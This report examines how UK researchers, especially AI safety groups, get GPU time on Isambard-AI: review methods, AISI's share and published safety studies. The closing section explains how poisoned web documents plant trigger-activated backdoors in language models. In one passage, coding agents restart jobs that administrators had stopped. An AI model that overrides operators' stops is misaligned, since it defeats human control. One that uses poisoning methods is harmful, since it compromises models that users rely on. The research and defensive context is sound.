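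Telescope time is the closest parallel to supercomputer time, since in both cases scientists compete for hours on one expensive machine. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on telescope proposals and, according to Physics Today, found no significant difference from the usual committees. This is encouraging, but it only shows that applicants judge proposals about as well as committees, whose judgements may themselves be unreliable. The study also supplemented the reviewers with language-processing software, which is not part of UKRI's published procedure.

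The best direct comparison comes from the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, which had applicants and a conventional panel assess the same proposals for a humanities programme. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2025) evaluated the experiment for the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders make decisions. In RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*, the institute gives these results from about 140 proposals:

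- Each reviewer spent about 60% less time reading, or about 87% less once the panel's meeting was included.
- Each proposal received at least three times as much reading time in total.
- Applicants applied the scoring criteria as consistently as experienced panel members.
- Eight of the ten proposals that the applicants chose also reached the panel's final stage.
- 83% of successful applicants and 60% of unsuccessful ones were positive about taking part in such a process again.

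The first two results mean the method spreads the work among more people but increases the total. The overlap with the panel is good, but reaching a panel's final stage is easier than winning its approval. Humanities proposals may also be easier for an outsider to judge than technical requests for GPU time. RoRI also reports that a UKRI trial more than halved review time. Speed may matter more for compute than for most grants, because unused GPU hours are lost.

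One argument against distributed peer review is that nobody discusses the proposals. Social Science Space's *Could distributed peer review better decide grant funding* (2025) notes that a panel's debate can produce a more nuanced understanding of a proposal, but can also let dominant personalities decide the outcome. When reviewers work separately, one reviewer's misunderstanding goes into the score uncorrected.

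The method also places a burden on applicants. The five 250-word reviews are short, but each requires a careful reading of a technical proposal, and applicants who miss the deadline lose the award. UKRI (2026) acknowledges that this can be difficult for early-career researchers and people who work part-time. The Volkswagen Foundation concludes that the method will not completely replace panels but could improve the review of selected types of funding.

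The most serious objection for a small field is that reviewers may not know the subject. In the Innovator trial, UKRI did not match proposals to reviewers by subject, and expected the reviewers' expertise to "reflect that of the underlying applicant population". That is reasonable if the applicants all work in one discipline, but riskier in a call like AI Open Access, which included fusion physicists, medical researchers and materials scientists.

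The lottery is easier to defend. When only a handful of people with different standards score each proposal, small differences between the averages mean little, and drawing lots at least avoids treating them as meaningful. The drawback is that applicants who write a strong proposal and lose the draw learn nothing that would help them next time.

### A safety project under these rules

Priya, an imaginary postdoctoral researcher, wants to know whether certain changes in post-training make a language model less likely to deceive its users. She plans to compare five methods on an open-weight model, training each version four times to separate real effects from chance. If each training run takes 4,000 GPU hours, as EngGPT2's post-training did, the twenty runs need 80,000. She allows another 20,000 for testing the models, which makes 100,000 in all.

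Gateway would provide a tenth of that, rising to 15,000 GPU hours with the one-off extension. With the extension, Priya could run three of her twenty training runs, enough for a pilot study but not for a reliable comparison. UKRI sets no limit on applications per researcher, so she could apply again, but each application has to be a standalone project and new users get priority. AI for Science, with its minimum of 200,000 GPU hours, would have been too large for her. Only Innovator and AI Open Access suited a project of this size, and both have closed.

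If Priya had applied to AI Open Access in July 2026, her first problem would have been that AI safety was not on the list of priority areas. The closest area was "AI for scientific discovery", because it covered the "development of novel algorithms and software tools". A method for making models more honest is a novel algorithm, but its purpose is not scientific discovery, and reviewers scored how well applications fit their priority area. She could have argued that scientists need AI systems that do not conceal their mistakes. To make that convincing, she might have had to test her models on scientific tasks, which would have changed the study.

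This rule affects safety researchers more than researchers in the fields the government named, and it became stricter during 2026. Innovator's reviewers asked whether a project was within AIRR's broad scope and whether it could advance the understanding of AI. A safety study could meet both tests without being presented as something else.

Priya's proposal would probably have gone to reviewers who use AI as a tool in other sciences. Some might find a study of deceptive models fascinating, and others might see little connection to the call. She would have had to explain from first principles why the problem matters and why she needed so many repeated runs. A materials scientist could expect more reviewers who already understood the subject. The rules probably create this disadvantage, but UKRI has not published scores by field that would confirm it.

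**Leadership.** Priya could not have led the project, because academic leads had to be lecturers or equivalent. Research software engineers who were senior enough were also eligible, since they count as academic employees. A lecturer in Priya's department could have applied on her behalf, but UKRI allowed each person to lead only one application. A group with one lecturer and three postdoctoral researchers could therefore put forward only one idea under that lecturer's name. The limit applies to every subject, but it probably affects AI safety more because the field is young and many of its researchers have not yet reached a senior post.

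**Staff.** The award would not have paid Priya's salary, so the group would have needed another grant covering the same months. This condition applies in every field and favours groups that already have money. The government sometimes provides funding and computing time together. Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research* describes a call for a new Fundamental AI Research Lab, which will receive up to £40 million over six years and AIRR time worth tens of millions of pounds. But the call is for a single laboratory, which a panel chaired by a Google DeepMind vice-president was to choose.

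**Interruptions.** UKRI and BIST could have paused her access to make room for high-priority projects or urgent national needs. They promised as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. For a project like Priya's, the damage would probably be small. Using 100,000 GPU hours evenly over six months takes about 23 GPUs, and after a one-month pause she would need about 27 to finish on time. But AI Open Access also imposed usage quotas, which might stop her from catching up. These risks don't depend on the subject of the research, but a pause would do more damage to a project that needs hundreds of GPUs at once.

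Safety researchers at charities or small companies can apply to Gateway and are exempt from the lecturer rule on the larger routes, but they face other conditions under UK subsidy law. Only research organisations can use AIRR for fundamental research. Other bodies have to describe their work as a feasibility study, industrial research or experimental development and pay part of the cost. For a small organisation doing a feasibility study, the compute can make up at most 70% of the project's eligible costs. A safety charity with two or three staff may meet that condition through their salaries if it has already raised the money for them.

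### Calls that come close to naming safety

None of the AIRR calls lists AI safety as a priority area. Gateway, the route with the smallest awards, comes closest. Its examples of suitable topics include "robustness and reliability", which UKRI explains as algorithms that resist adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model misbehave) and can clearly explain their decisions. Much safety research fits that description. Another example, "ethical and responsible AI", refers to bias and data privacy. Gateway's assessors also ask how a project supports the government's industrial strategy, its missions or "other relevant policy priorities", and a safety researcher could cite the government's own support for AISI.

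The Sovereign AI call of 2025 included "fundamental AI research" and "AI for defence and national security". Priya's project might have qualified under the first, and a study of whether models help people carry out cyberattacks might have qualified under the second. But researchers had only a week to apply, which favoured groups with a proposal ready.

Some public funders outside the AIRR routes address AI safety more directly. In 2026 UKRI opened a call for early- and mid-career researchers with risky ideas for making AI systems more explainable. It used distributed peer review there too, but recognised that the reviewing could be hard on such applicants and let other members of their teams help meet the requirement. AISI's Alignment Project, which is explicitly about safety, opened as a £15 million programme for research on keeping advanced AI systems "safe, secure and beneficial to society",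 according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. Its backers include Amazon Web Services, a large commercial cloud provider. A grant from such a programme could pay for the staff time that an AIRR award leaves out, but the researcher would still have to win GPU hours in a separate competition or find them elsewhere.

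## Who has received the time, and is there enough of it?

The main study of who uses AIRR, by the consultancy London Economics, covers Isambard-AI and Dawn together. BIST published it in November 2026 as a baseline evaluation, so the government presumably intends to measure later results against it. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts, lists the contract for the study at £265,224, running from February 2025 to March 2026. The full Isambard-AI machine opened midway through that period, so the consultants could observe at most about eight months of normal service.

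London Economics found that universities were the heaviest users. Researchers at 43 UK universities ran 414 projects, an average of just under ten per university. Salmon's summary of the evaluation gives no breakdown by university, and a few large institutions may account for most of the projects. The UK has well over a hundred universities, so most had no project.

The consultants also surveyed users, the vast majority of whom said that the benefits of AIRR outweighed the time and resources it took to get access. About two-fifths said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Salmon does not give the number of respondents or the response rate. With 100 replies, chance alone could move a figure of 40% by about ten points in either direction. A low response rate could distort it further, because satisfied users may be more willing to reply.

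One question in the contract was whether AIRR had contributed to "safer AI", alongside scientific output, skills and adoption. Salmon describes findings on innovation, skills and partnerships between universities and industry, but none on safety.

London Economics won a second contract in December 2025, worth £214,422, to develop a way of quantifying the benefits of public spending on AI compute (Contracts Finder (2025)). This probably led to the companion report with the estimate of £6 for every £1 spent. Emma Hindley, the official in charge of AIRR, said on the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's podcast *Node to Node* in mid-2026 that the government's analysis of the machine's value dated from a few months earlier, when the machine was not yet full. She did not name the study, but the dates fit the companion report.

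### What a survey of users can show

The two-fifths figure shows that many users credit AIRR with a result, but not how many would have got the same result without it. A group that UKRI turned down might have rented GPUs, used its university's own cluster, chosen a smaller model or waited a year.

Another survey, from May 2026, came closer to asking about this. Olson reports that 87% of Isambard-AI's users were doing work they could not have done without free access. That is plausible given what GPUs cost, but it still depends on users' guesses about what they would have done, and they have an interest in keeping the service free. Neither figure includes unsuccessful applicants, who know from experience what happens without an award.

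UKRI already draws lots between proposals of similar quality, so it could obtain a proper comparison group at little cost. Winners and losers within the same tier of a draw should differ only by chance. An evaluator could ask both groups two years later what they had produced. If 40% of winners and 25% of losers reported a new product, AIRR's contribution would be about 15 percentage points, well below the 40% an evaluator might infer from surveying only the winners.

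Such a study would have to compare newcomers with other newcomers, because Gateway's lottery favours them. Some losers would win time at a second attempt, which would make the effect of receiving time look smaller than it is. UKRI does not appear to have announced such a study.

Which outcome is measured would also matter for safety research. A study showing that a popular training method fails to make models honest could be very valuable without leading to a product. An evaluator would need to count published findings and, preferably, check whether any developer had changed its methods because of them.

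### Universities, companies and start-ups

Olson reported in December 2026 that about three-quarters of Isambard-AI's time goes to academic research and roughly a quarter to companies, mostly small and medium-sized ones. The machine can provide 47.7 million GPU hours a year, so academic research would get about 36 million and companies about 12 million. These two shares account for all of the machine's time, but AISI also has a share. Olson may have counted AISI's hours as academic research, in which case universities receive less than three-quarters.

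The number of projects has grown quickly. In *Agentic Ops*, a presentation by BriCS staff, Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues (2026) reported about 850 current projects with 3,800 users in July 2026, and expected to take on around 1,000 new projects a year. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* gives first-year totals of around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users. The two sets of figures are consistent if some projects had already finished.

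An equal split of the machine's 5,448 GPUs would give each of the 850 projects about six, but a fairly small number of large projects probably uses most of the time. If all 850 were Gateway projects with the maximum award of 10,000 GPU hours, their awards would total 8.5 million hours, less than a fifth of what the machine can provide in a year, yet BriCS says the machine is full.

Two early large users were universities. University College London's UK-LLM project trained language models that support Welsh, Cornish and Scots Gaelic, and Imperial College London's Nightingale AI combines large sets of NHS data. Simon McIntosh-Smith, the director of BriCS, said on a podcast that health was probably the largest field on the machine.

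The companies include start-ups that the government's Sovereign AI programme supports. The first six to receive computing time were Prima Mente, Doubleword, Cosine, Cursive, Odyssey and Twig. According to the University of Bristol, their work ranges from Alzheimer's research and the design of microbes to coding assistants and cheaper inference. None of the six appears to work mainly on AI safety. Six awards at the programme's maximum of 1 million GPU hours each would use an eighth of the machine's annual capacity, or half of the companies' one-quarter share.

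### Counting the safety projects

There appears to be no public count of AI safety projects on Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* describes two by AISI but gives no total. The overall number of projects can also be hard to establish. In January 2026 DSIT reported more than 350 on Dawn alone, which looks high compared with London Economics' total of 414 university projects on both machines.

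A count would first require a public list of projects. DiRAC, a British supercomputing facility used by astronomers and physicists, already publishes one. After each call, its *project allocations* page lists each successful project's title, lead researcher, dates and amount of computing time. The United States has also been fairly open about its equivalent of AIRR. The US Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) announced the programme's first awards and named AI safety as one of their themes.

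Someone would then have to decide which projects count as safety research. A study of how to stop a language model from deceiving people clearly counts. A project that makes a cancer-detection model more reliable on blurred scans is harder to classify, because it prevents harm but has little to do with the dangers of advanced AI. Such decisions could change the total several-fold. Two people could classify the projects independently, and UKRI could publish totals under both a narrow and a broad definition.

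GPU hours would be more informative than the number of projects, because a hundred Gateway awards use as much of the machine as a single award of 1 million GPU hours. Some AISI projects may be too sensitive to list by title, but the government could still publish their combined hours.

The simplest method would be to ask on the application form whether the project is AI safety research. UKRI could then compare the success rates of safety proposals and other proposals. This would test whether safety researchers are at a disadvantage when their reviewers come from other sciences. Searching published papers for acknowledgements of Isambard-AI would be slower and would miss projects that failed or have not finished.

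### How scarce is the time?

Use of the full machine rose gradually after it opened in summer 2025, and most early users were academics. Gilham and colleagues report that the number and variety of users increased rapidly in spring 2026 and that the machine approached full use. By mid-2026, McIntosh-Smith was describing it as "full all the time now".

At about the same time, the government increased the share of AIRR for start-ups. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported in June that the programme had received over 200 applications in three months, for a total of more than 67 million GPU hours. That is 1.4 times what Isambard-AI can provide in a year.

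| Period | Measure | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| To about March 2026 | Capacity compared with users' demand | Sufficient, with first signs of a limit | London Economics, in Salmon |
| First year | Requests compared with each call's budget | Every call oversubscribed | University of Bristol |
| Three months to June 2026 | Hours requested by start-ups | More than 67 million | Sovereign AI |
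| Mid-2026 | Use of the machine | "Full all the time" | Bristol Centre for Supercomputing |
| December 2026 | Use of the machine | More than 90% | Olson |

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings is due to timing. London Economics mostly studied the months when the machine was filling up. It attributed the first signs of a shortage to new allocations, particularly those for Sovereign AI, and the later reports describe what happened after those allocations began.

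The calls were oversubscribed even in the early months because oversubscription is measured against the budget that officials set for each call. A call might offer 2 million GPU hours and receive requests for 6 million while other parts of the machine stand idle. Applicants could therefore face strong competition in autumn 2025 even though the machine had spare capacity.

Applicants also tend to request more time than they need when it is free. Asking for 150,000 GPU hours costs no more than asking for 50,000, and applicants may worry about running out. A fee would discourage this, but McIntosh-Smith told Olson that some socially valuable projects would then miss out.

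The 67 million GPU hours requested are weak evidence of the size of the shortage. The average request was about 335,000 hours, and the programme will presumably turn many applicants down. If it accepted one in ten, with average requests, it would need 6.7 million hours, or 14% of the machine's annual capacity. Sovereign AI also published the 67 million figure to explain why it was expanding its offer, so it had a reason to choose an impressive one.

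The expansion itself may matter more to universities, because the machine is already full and extra hours for start-ups have to come from other users. Sovereign AI is doubling the compute available to its start-ups but has not said how many GPU hours that means. Zenith could meet some of the demand if start-ups are willing to adapt their software to it.

Once a machine is full, usage figures no longer measure unmet demand. The best measure of the shortage would be the GPU hours requested in proposals that UKRI judged good enough but could not support. UKRI should already have this information, and it could publish the hours requested and awarded in each tier without naming any applicant.

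For now, the evidence suggests that there was enough time for most accepted users until early 2026 and that there has been a shortage since about that spring, though nobody outside government can say how large it is. The shortage need not prevent a modest amount of safety research. A project the size of Priya's, at 100,000 GPU hours, would use 0.2% of the machine's annual capacity, and fifty such projects would use about a tenth. Whether they get that time depends on the priorities officials set when allocating time on a full machine.

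### Files and staff can also run short

A project with enough GPU hours can still lose time to other limits. Isambard-AI's main storage system can hold only a fixed number of files, whatever their size. One user created about a billion, which took up only about 47 of its roughly 20,000 terabytes. Several other projects had more than 100 million each, and together they reached the limit. Gilham and colleagues describe the episode from the view of a researcher with hundreds of thousands of GPU hours, who finds that the computer has gone down and then has to spend time deleting files because of a limit they had never heard of.

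BriCS responded with quotas and a tutorial on packing many files into one. Safety researchers could easily run into the same problem, since testing a model may produce millions of short answers and the simplest program saves each one in its own file.

Many users now have AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks by itself) write their code and manage their jobs. Some agents have overloaded shared parts of the system, for example by requesting updates from the scheduling program ten times a second. Others have immediately restarted tasks that administrators had stopped.

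BriCS has more than 100 users for each member of its team, which had grown to about 35 people by summer 2026. It is testing an AI assistant that drafts replies to routine support requests, with a person checking them at first. If this works, it should help beginners most, because they need more support and a three-month Gateway project has little time to spare.

BriCS is also preparing an inference service, which will let users send questions to models already running on Isambard-AI. This would suit many safety studies of open-weight models, since the researchers would not have to set up the models themselves. The service will presumably use some of the same GPUs, so it will add to demand for them.

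### Can the forecast of future demand be right?

BIST also commissioned the consultancy Technopolis to estimate current and future UK demand for AI compute. Salmon reports the estimates as 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year now, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Technopolis counts in H100 hours, so the figures should be directly comparable with Isambard-AI's.

Demand on that scale would keep 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s busy all the time, as many chips as about 700 to 840 machines the size of Isambard-AI would hold. Demand might be that high if Technopolis included all the computing that British companies and consumers use through commercial services, much of which runs in foreign data centres.

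But Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet around 15% of the UK's current demand for advanced compute. Fifteen per cent of 33 to 40 billion GPU hours is 5 to 6 billion, more than 100 times the output of Isambard-AI. The UK's other public machines do not come close to supplying the rest.

Suppose all the national facilities together supply twice as many GPU hours as Isambard-AI, which is probably an overestimate. If that met 15% of demand, total demand would be about 640 million hours a year. The published estimate is 50 to 60 times larger.

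Reading "billion" as a slip for "million" does not solve the problem either. Fifteen per cent of 33 to 40 million is 5 or 6 million hours, far less than Isambard-AI alone now delivers. More likely, the two numbers measure different things. The 15% may be a proportion of users or of the types of computing they reported in a survey, while the total comes from a much broader model of the economy. Salmon's summary is unclear on this point. Until the definitions are clear, the total is not a sound basis for calculating how many more GPUs the government ought to buy.

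The 2031 figure implies about 126 million H100s. At the 660 watts that BriCS allows each superchip, they would need about 83 gigawatts, more than twice the UK's average electricity demand. The forecast is therefore for computing on a far larger scale than AIRR provides. This does not prove the forecast wrong, because newer chips do more work per watt and many of them would be abroad.

In Technopolis's survey, almost half of respondents got compute from local or private clusters, and companies relied heavily on commercial cloud services. National facilities accounted for just under a third of academic use. Technopolis warns that its sample probably contains too many people who already use national facilities, so the true share may be lower.

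Technopolis also found that references to AI in arts and humanities research had risen by more than 200% over five years, the fastest growth of any field. The increase is a poor guide to demand for GPU hours, since a historian may mention AI without training a model, and the field may have started from a low base. But it supports the view that applicants for AIRR time will come from an increasingly wide range of subjects.

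The forecast's growth rate may be more reliable than its totals, if Technopolis counted the same things in both years. Demand in the forecast rises from 33–40 billion GPU hours to 1.1 trillion in five years, roughly doubling every year. The government's target of expanding AIRR twentyfold between 2025 and 2030 requires growth of about 82% a year. If demand and AIRR both grew at these rates, AIRR would meet a smaller share of the country's demand in 2030 than it does now.

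## What does the AI Security Institute receive, and whom does it let in?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests advanced AI models and researches how to make them safer. Ministers promised it time on Isambard-AI before the machine existed, so it doesn't have to apply through UKRI's calls. AISI can pass some of that time to researchers outside government, which gives university safety groups another possible way to use the machine even though it is full.

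### From priority access to dedicated access

AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, and was involved with the Bristol machine from the beginning. According to the AI Security Institute, the Taskforce's progress report of 30 October 2023 listed helping to "establish the UK's fastest supercomputer" among its recent achievements. Two days later the UK government promised the Taskforce priority access to AIRR for work on dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* repeated the promise. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) extended the promise to the Taskforce's successor, because both testing models and safety research would "depend on access to compute".

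The terms of the University of Bristol's grant also include AI safety. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 4* says one purpose of the machine is research "that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". Its *Schedule 1* lists AI safety research first among the purposes and includes the Taskforce among the public bodies that may use the system. The grant runs until December 2029, so this wording still applies despite the government's turn towards economic growth. It probably has little practical effect, because the terms bind the university, which allocates only about 5% of the machine's time.

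By April 2024, AISI had its own place in the plans for dividing up the machine. A diagram in the presentation *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024) lists it separately from the DSIT and UKRI schemes and from the shares of the University of Bristol and the National Composites Centre, whose site houses the computer. Only the first phase, 3% of the eventual machine, was available at that point, and even a full year of sole use would have given AISI less than 1.5 million GPU hours. The whole machine opened more than 20 months after the original promise.

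In July 2025 the wording changed from priority to dedicated access. DSIT undertook to "guarantee dedicated compute access" for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, and ministers told the UK Parliament that this was part of a new allocation model based on national priorities. Dedicated access means that officials set aside a certain amount of compute, whereas priority access normally means a place at the front of the queue. A reserved amount is easier to plan around, especially on a machine that is always full, but its value depends on its size.

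### What the £1.5 billion counts

The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in AIRR and the "exascale supercomputing programme". That figure appears to be the cost of national machines that AISI shares with thousands of other users, including some machines not yet built. AISI's own funding is £66 million a year.

AISI does not appear to have published a breakdown. The government's announcements allow several totals, none of which comes to exactly £1.5 billion.

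| What is counted | Total | Part for Edinburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Promises of 2023: £300 million for AIRR, £900 million for exascale computing and AI | Up to £1.2 billion | Up to £900 million |
| Promises of 2025: over £1 billion for AIRR, up to £750 million for Edinburgh | About £1.75 billion | Up to £750 million |
| AIRR machines running in December 2026 | About £390 million | None |

*Totals by arithmetic. The two sums promised in 2023 may overlap.*

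The phrase "exascale supercomputing programme" suggests that the figure dates from before August 2024, when the government shelved the first Edinburgh machine. If so, it must include another pledge, because the 2023 promises in the table fall at least £300 million short. Edinburgh's share could have been as much as £900 million, or three-fifths of the £1.5 billion. If AISI has updated the figure for the 2025 plans, Edinburgh's share is probably somewhat under half. Either way, much of the compute in AISI's claim belongs to a machine that is not due online until December 2027 and will mainly run simulations.

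The bottom row of the table is the best guide to what AISI can use now. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts the investment in Isambard-AI and Dawn at about £350 million by 2030. Adding Zenith's £36 million brings the total to about £386 million, roughly a quarter of the advertised sum. Much of that money pays for things other than chips. The University of Bristol values each superchip at around £25,000, so all 5,448 are worth about £136 million, or 60% of what Isambard-AI cost. The grant also had to cover the site, electricity, security and staff.

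### How large is AISI's share?

The number of GPU hours AISI receives does not appear to be public. In April 2026, Narayan told Parliament the total capacity of AIRR, and AISI describes its own access only in pounds.

Other users' GPU hours are easier to find than AISI's. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes two AISI projects without giving hours for either, but it reports 50,000 for a study of financial forecasting, 180,000 for research on video of human movement and more than half a million for UK-LLM. Prima Mente, one of the Sovereign AI start-ups, has access to a million.

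Officials could presumably produce the total, since the machine's 2024 design included a system for metering and reporting use. Anyone could request the number from UKRI under the Freedom of Information Act. The government might refuse on security grounds if the answer revealed something about particular studies, but a single annual total would reveal very little.

If the £225 million covers the machine and the five years of operation described in the grant, each available GPU hour costs the public about 94 pence. One per cent of the machine would be 477,000 GPU hours a year and cost about £450,000. A 5% share, the same as the University of Bristol's, would be 2.4 million GPU hours a year and cost £2.25 million, or about 3% of AISI's annual funding. That is about 270 GPUs running all year, fewer than three for each of AISI's 100 or more technical staff. AISI would probably pay more to rent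 the same chips commercially. Still, unless its share is very large, the £1.5 billion figure overstates what AISI gets.

AISI's priority does not seem to extend to the daily running of the machine. In its *Resource Management Model*, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) expects every project to spread its hours evenly over its lifetime and to stay within its allocation and the queue limits. It puts quick access to small amounts of compute ahead of keeping every GPU busy. These principles include no exception for AISI, so its advantage probably comes earlier, when officials divide up the hours. Its jobs then probably wait in the same queue as everyone else's. UKRI and BIST could pause other projects for an AISI study in an emergency, but there is no public sign that they have done so.

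### Which of its work needs Isambard-AI?

AISI is best known for testing companies' models before release, work that depends very little on Isambard-AI. It had begun such tests by early February 2024, before the first superchips reached Bristol. In November and December of that year, while BriCS was still preparing the main installation for use, AISI published the results of tests it had run with its American counterpart on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

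Companies normally keep the weights of their best models secret. An outside tester sends questions or tasks to a model that runs on the company's own chips or those of a cloud provider, and gets the answers. The tester needs computers to set up the tasks and record the results, but not many GPUs. For this work, AISI most needs the companies' permission, which they have pledged to give.

AISI needs its own GPUs when it has to control the model itself. For example, it needs them to train a model from scratch on deliberately corrupted data, as it did on Isambard-AI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It also needs them to alter an open-weight model and see whether its safeguards survive. Testing an open-weight model without altering it takes GPUs too, because somebody has to run the model, but far fewer than training does.

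Secrecy could be another reason to use a public machine. In 2023 the UK government argued that only governments can test for some threats to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. It suggested that AISI might develop secure ways to train models on sensitive data. Researchers who did this through a company's service would have to send it the data. Using Isambard-AI would avoid this, but neither AISI nor BriCS appears to have confirmed that AISI uses it for secret work.

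The University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026) confirms only that AISI uses Isambard-AI to study the risks and safety challenges of advanced AI. It is unknown how much of its testing runs there. Losing its share of the machine would probably do little harm to AISI's tests of closed models, but could stop much of its experimental research on how training makes models safe or unsafe.

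### Geodesic Research, an outside user

The clearest example of AISI letting an outside group use Isambard-AI is Geodesic Research, a non-profit that studies how the early stages of training affect a model's later behaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) write that their work "was made possible only by" AISI's support in granting them access to the machine. Five of the seven researchers work at Geodesic, one at AISI and one at OpenAI.

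Acknowledgements usually give generous credit, so they don't show whether a Gateway award would have been enough. The main experiments trained an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters on about 600 million extra tokens, then on about 258 million tokens of general post-training. By the usual formula, this takes at most 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 440 GPU hours at 40% utilisation. A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU hours would cover just over twenty such runs.

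The study needed considerably more than that. The researchers compared seven kinds of training text and nine amounts of it, and fine-tuned their models on up to five versions of a further dataset. They also ran separate experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, and repeated part of the work on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Memory would have been another difficulty, because at 16 bytes per parameter, training the 120-billion-parameter model requires at least 20 GPUs at once, and training every parameter of the largest model would require at least 92. A Gateway award might have been enough for a smaller study on one model, but the full comparison would have been hard to fit into 10,000 hours and three months, so the acknowledgement is believable.

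Geodesic needed more than compute. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it credits for their commercial models, which it used to write training documents and grade answers. BriCS staff helped with technical problems, and Geodesic's general funding comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation. A university group with AISI's backing would need to find similar support, although it might already have salaries and technical staff covered.

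It is unclear how another group would make the same arrangement. BriCS lists the routes onto Isambard-AI as the UKRI calls, Sovereign AI and the University of Bristol's own scheme, but not AISI. AISI does not appear to run an application process for its share. Both AISI projects that BriCS has publicised were collaborations with AISI, so an outsider probably has to interest someone there in a joint project first.

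Access may come with conditions too. The university's grant terms require users to share useful results with the public and prohibit research for private gain. They also prohibit any use by the Taskforce that leads to commercial outcomes. The government has since given start-ups time on the machine, so it has presumably relaxed the ban on commercial use for them. It is not publicly known whether it has done the same for AISI's partners. Most university researchers would easily meet these conditions, since they intend to publish anyway.

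### The Alignment Project and other grants

AISI also gives out money, and it does hold open competitions for this. The largest is the Alignment Project. On 19 February 2026, AISI announced that new partners had raised the project's funding from £15 million to £27 million and that it was supporting 60 projects. If all the money goes to those projects, the average is £450,000, about the cost of 1% of Isambard-AI for a year.

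Besides paying salaries, a grant of that size may provide compute. Amazon Web Services is one of the programme's backers, and its contribution probably includes time on its own machines. This would be separate from AISI's share of Isambard-AI, and a grant does not appear to include time on that system. Cloud time could be more convenient for a small group, because the researchers would not have to wait for one of UKRI's calls or adapt their programs to Arm processors. But the number of GPU hours that cloud credits buy depends on the provider's prices.

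Some of the 60 projects are outside British universities. AISI says its grants aim to speed up research "globally", so counting all 60 would overstate what UK universities have gained.

An earlier and smaller programme, Systemic Safety Grants, offered researchers in universities, companies and civil society up to £200,000 each to study how society can withstand the risks of AI as more sectors adopt it. AISI ran the programme with two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported a total budget of £8.5 million, including £4 million for a first phase of about 20 projects. AISI announced 20 winners in April 2025. Much research of this kind uses surveys, policy analysis or small experiments, so a shortage of GPUs would limit it less than it would limit Geodesic's work.

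### Would AISI be a better route than an open call?

AISI would have clear advantages for Priya, the imaginary researcher who wants to make language models less deceptive. Her subject fits one of its listed research areas, how reliably AI systems behave as intended. AISI's staff would understand why she needed twenty training runs, and she would not have to present the study as a contribution to materials science or drug discovery. She would face no fixed deadline and no lottery. She might well get an answer sooner than from a UKRI call, though AISI has not published waiting times.

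Whether AISI could spare the 100,000 hours Priya needs depends partly on its share of the machine. They would take up 4% of AISI's computing time if its share is 5%, but 21% if its share is 1%.

The main drawback is that AISI supports research it is interested in, and its interests change. In 2023 the government expected the new institute to test models for bias and discrimination. AISI's current examples of research areas include cyber misuse, safeguards and control, but not bias. A university group that studies discriminatory outputs therefore has less reason to approach the institute than it did three years ago. UKRI's priorities also change, but it publishes its criteria before each call and sends applicants their reviewers' comments.

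Access through collaboration also favours people who already know someone at AISI. AISI has good reasons to work this way, since a co-author on its staff can judge the quality of a study and make sure that sensitive results are handled carefully. But a postdoctoral researcher at a university with no links to AISI may never learn that the route exists. A group that relied on AISI for its GPUs would also be in an awkward position if it wanted to criticise AISI's methods, or those of a company that gives AISI early access to its models. There is no evidence that AISI has turned anyone away for such a reason, but researchers may still avoid these subjects without being asked to.

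These drawbacks matter more because UKRI's larger open calls are closed as of December 2026. AISI therefore appears to be the only way onto Isambard-AI for a university safety researcher outside Bristol who needs more than a Gateway award.

AISI could make that route fairer by offering part of its share through a small open call. Ten projects of Priya's size would need a million GPU hours, which is about 2% of the machine's annual capacity and no more than one Sovereign AI start-up can receive. AISI could build on the selection process it used to choose 60 projects for the Alignment Project.

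## Which safety studies have used it, and what did they find?

Researchers usually acknowledge Isambard-AI in a standard sentence at the end of a paper, with the machine's grant number, so published studies are fairly easy to recognise even without a public list of projects. But the sentence doesn't include how many GPU hours a study used or which of its experiments ran in Bristol. These missing details matter for the best-known safety study to credit the machine, which is about corrupted training data.

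### How many documents does it take to corrupt a model?

Developers pre-train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could post documents that teach a model a hidden behaviour, which appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Security researchers call the behaviour a backdoor and the documents poison. A developer testing the finished model is unlikely to type the trigger by chance, so the backdoor can go unnoticed.

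Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to compromise a language model. The team came from AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used the usual 20 tokens of text per parameter and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained every combination three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

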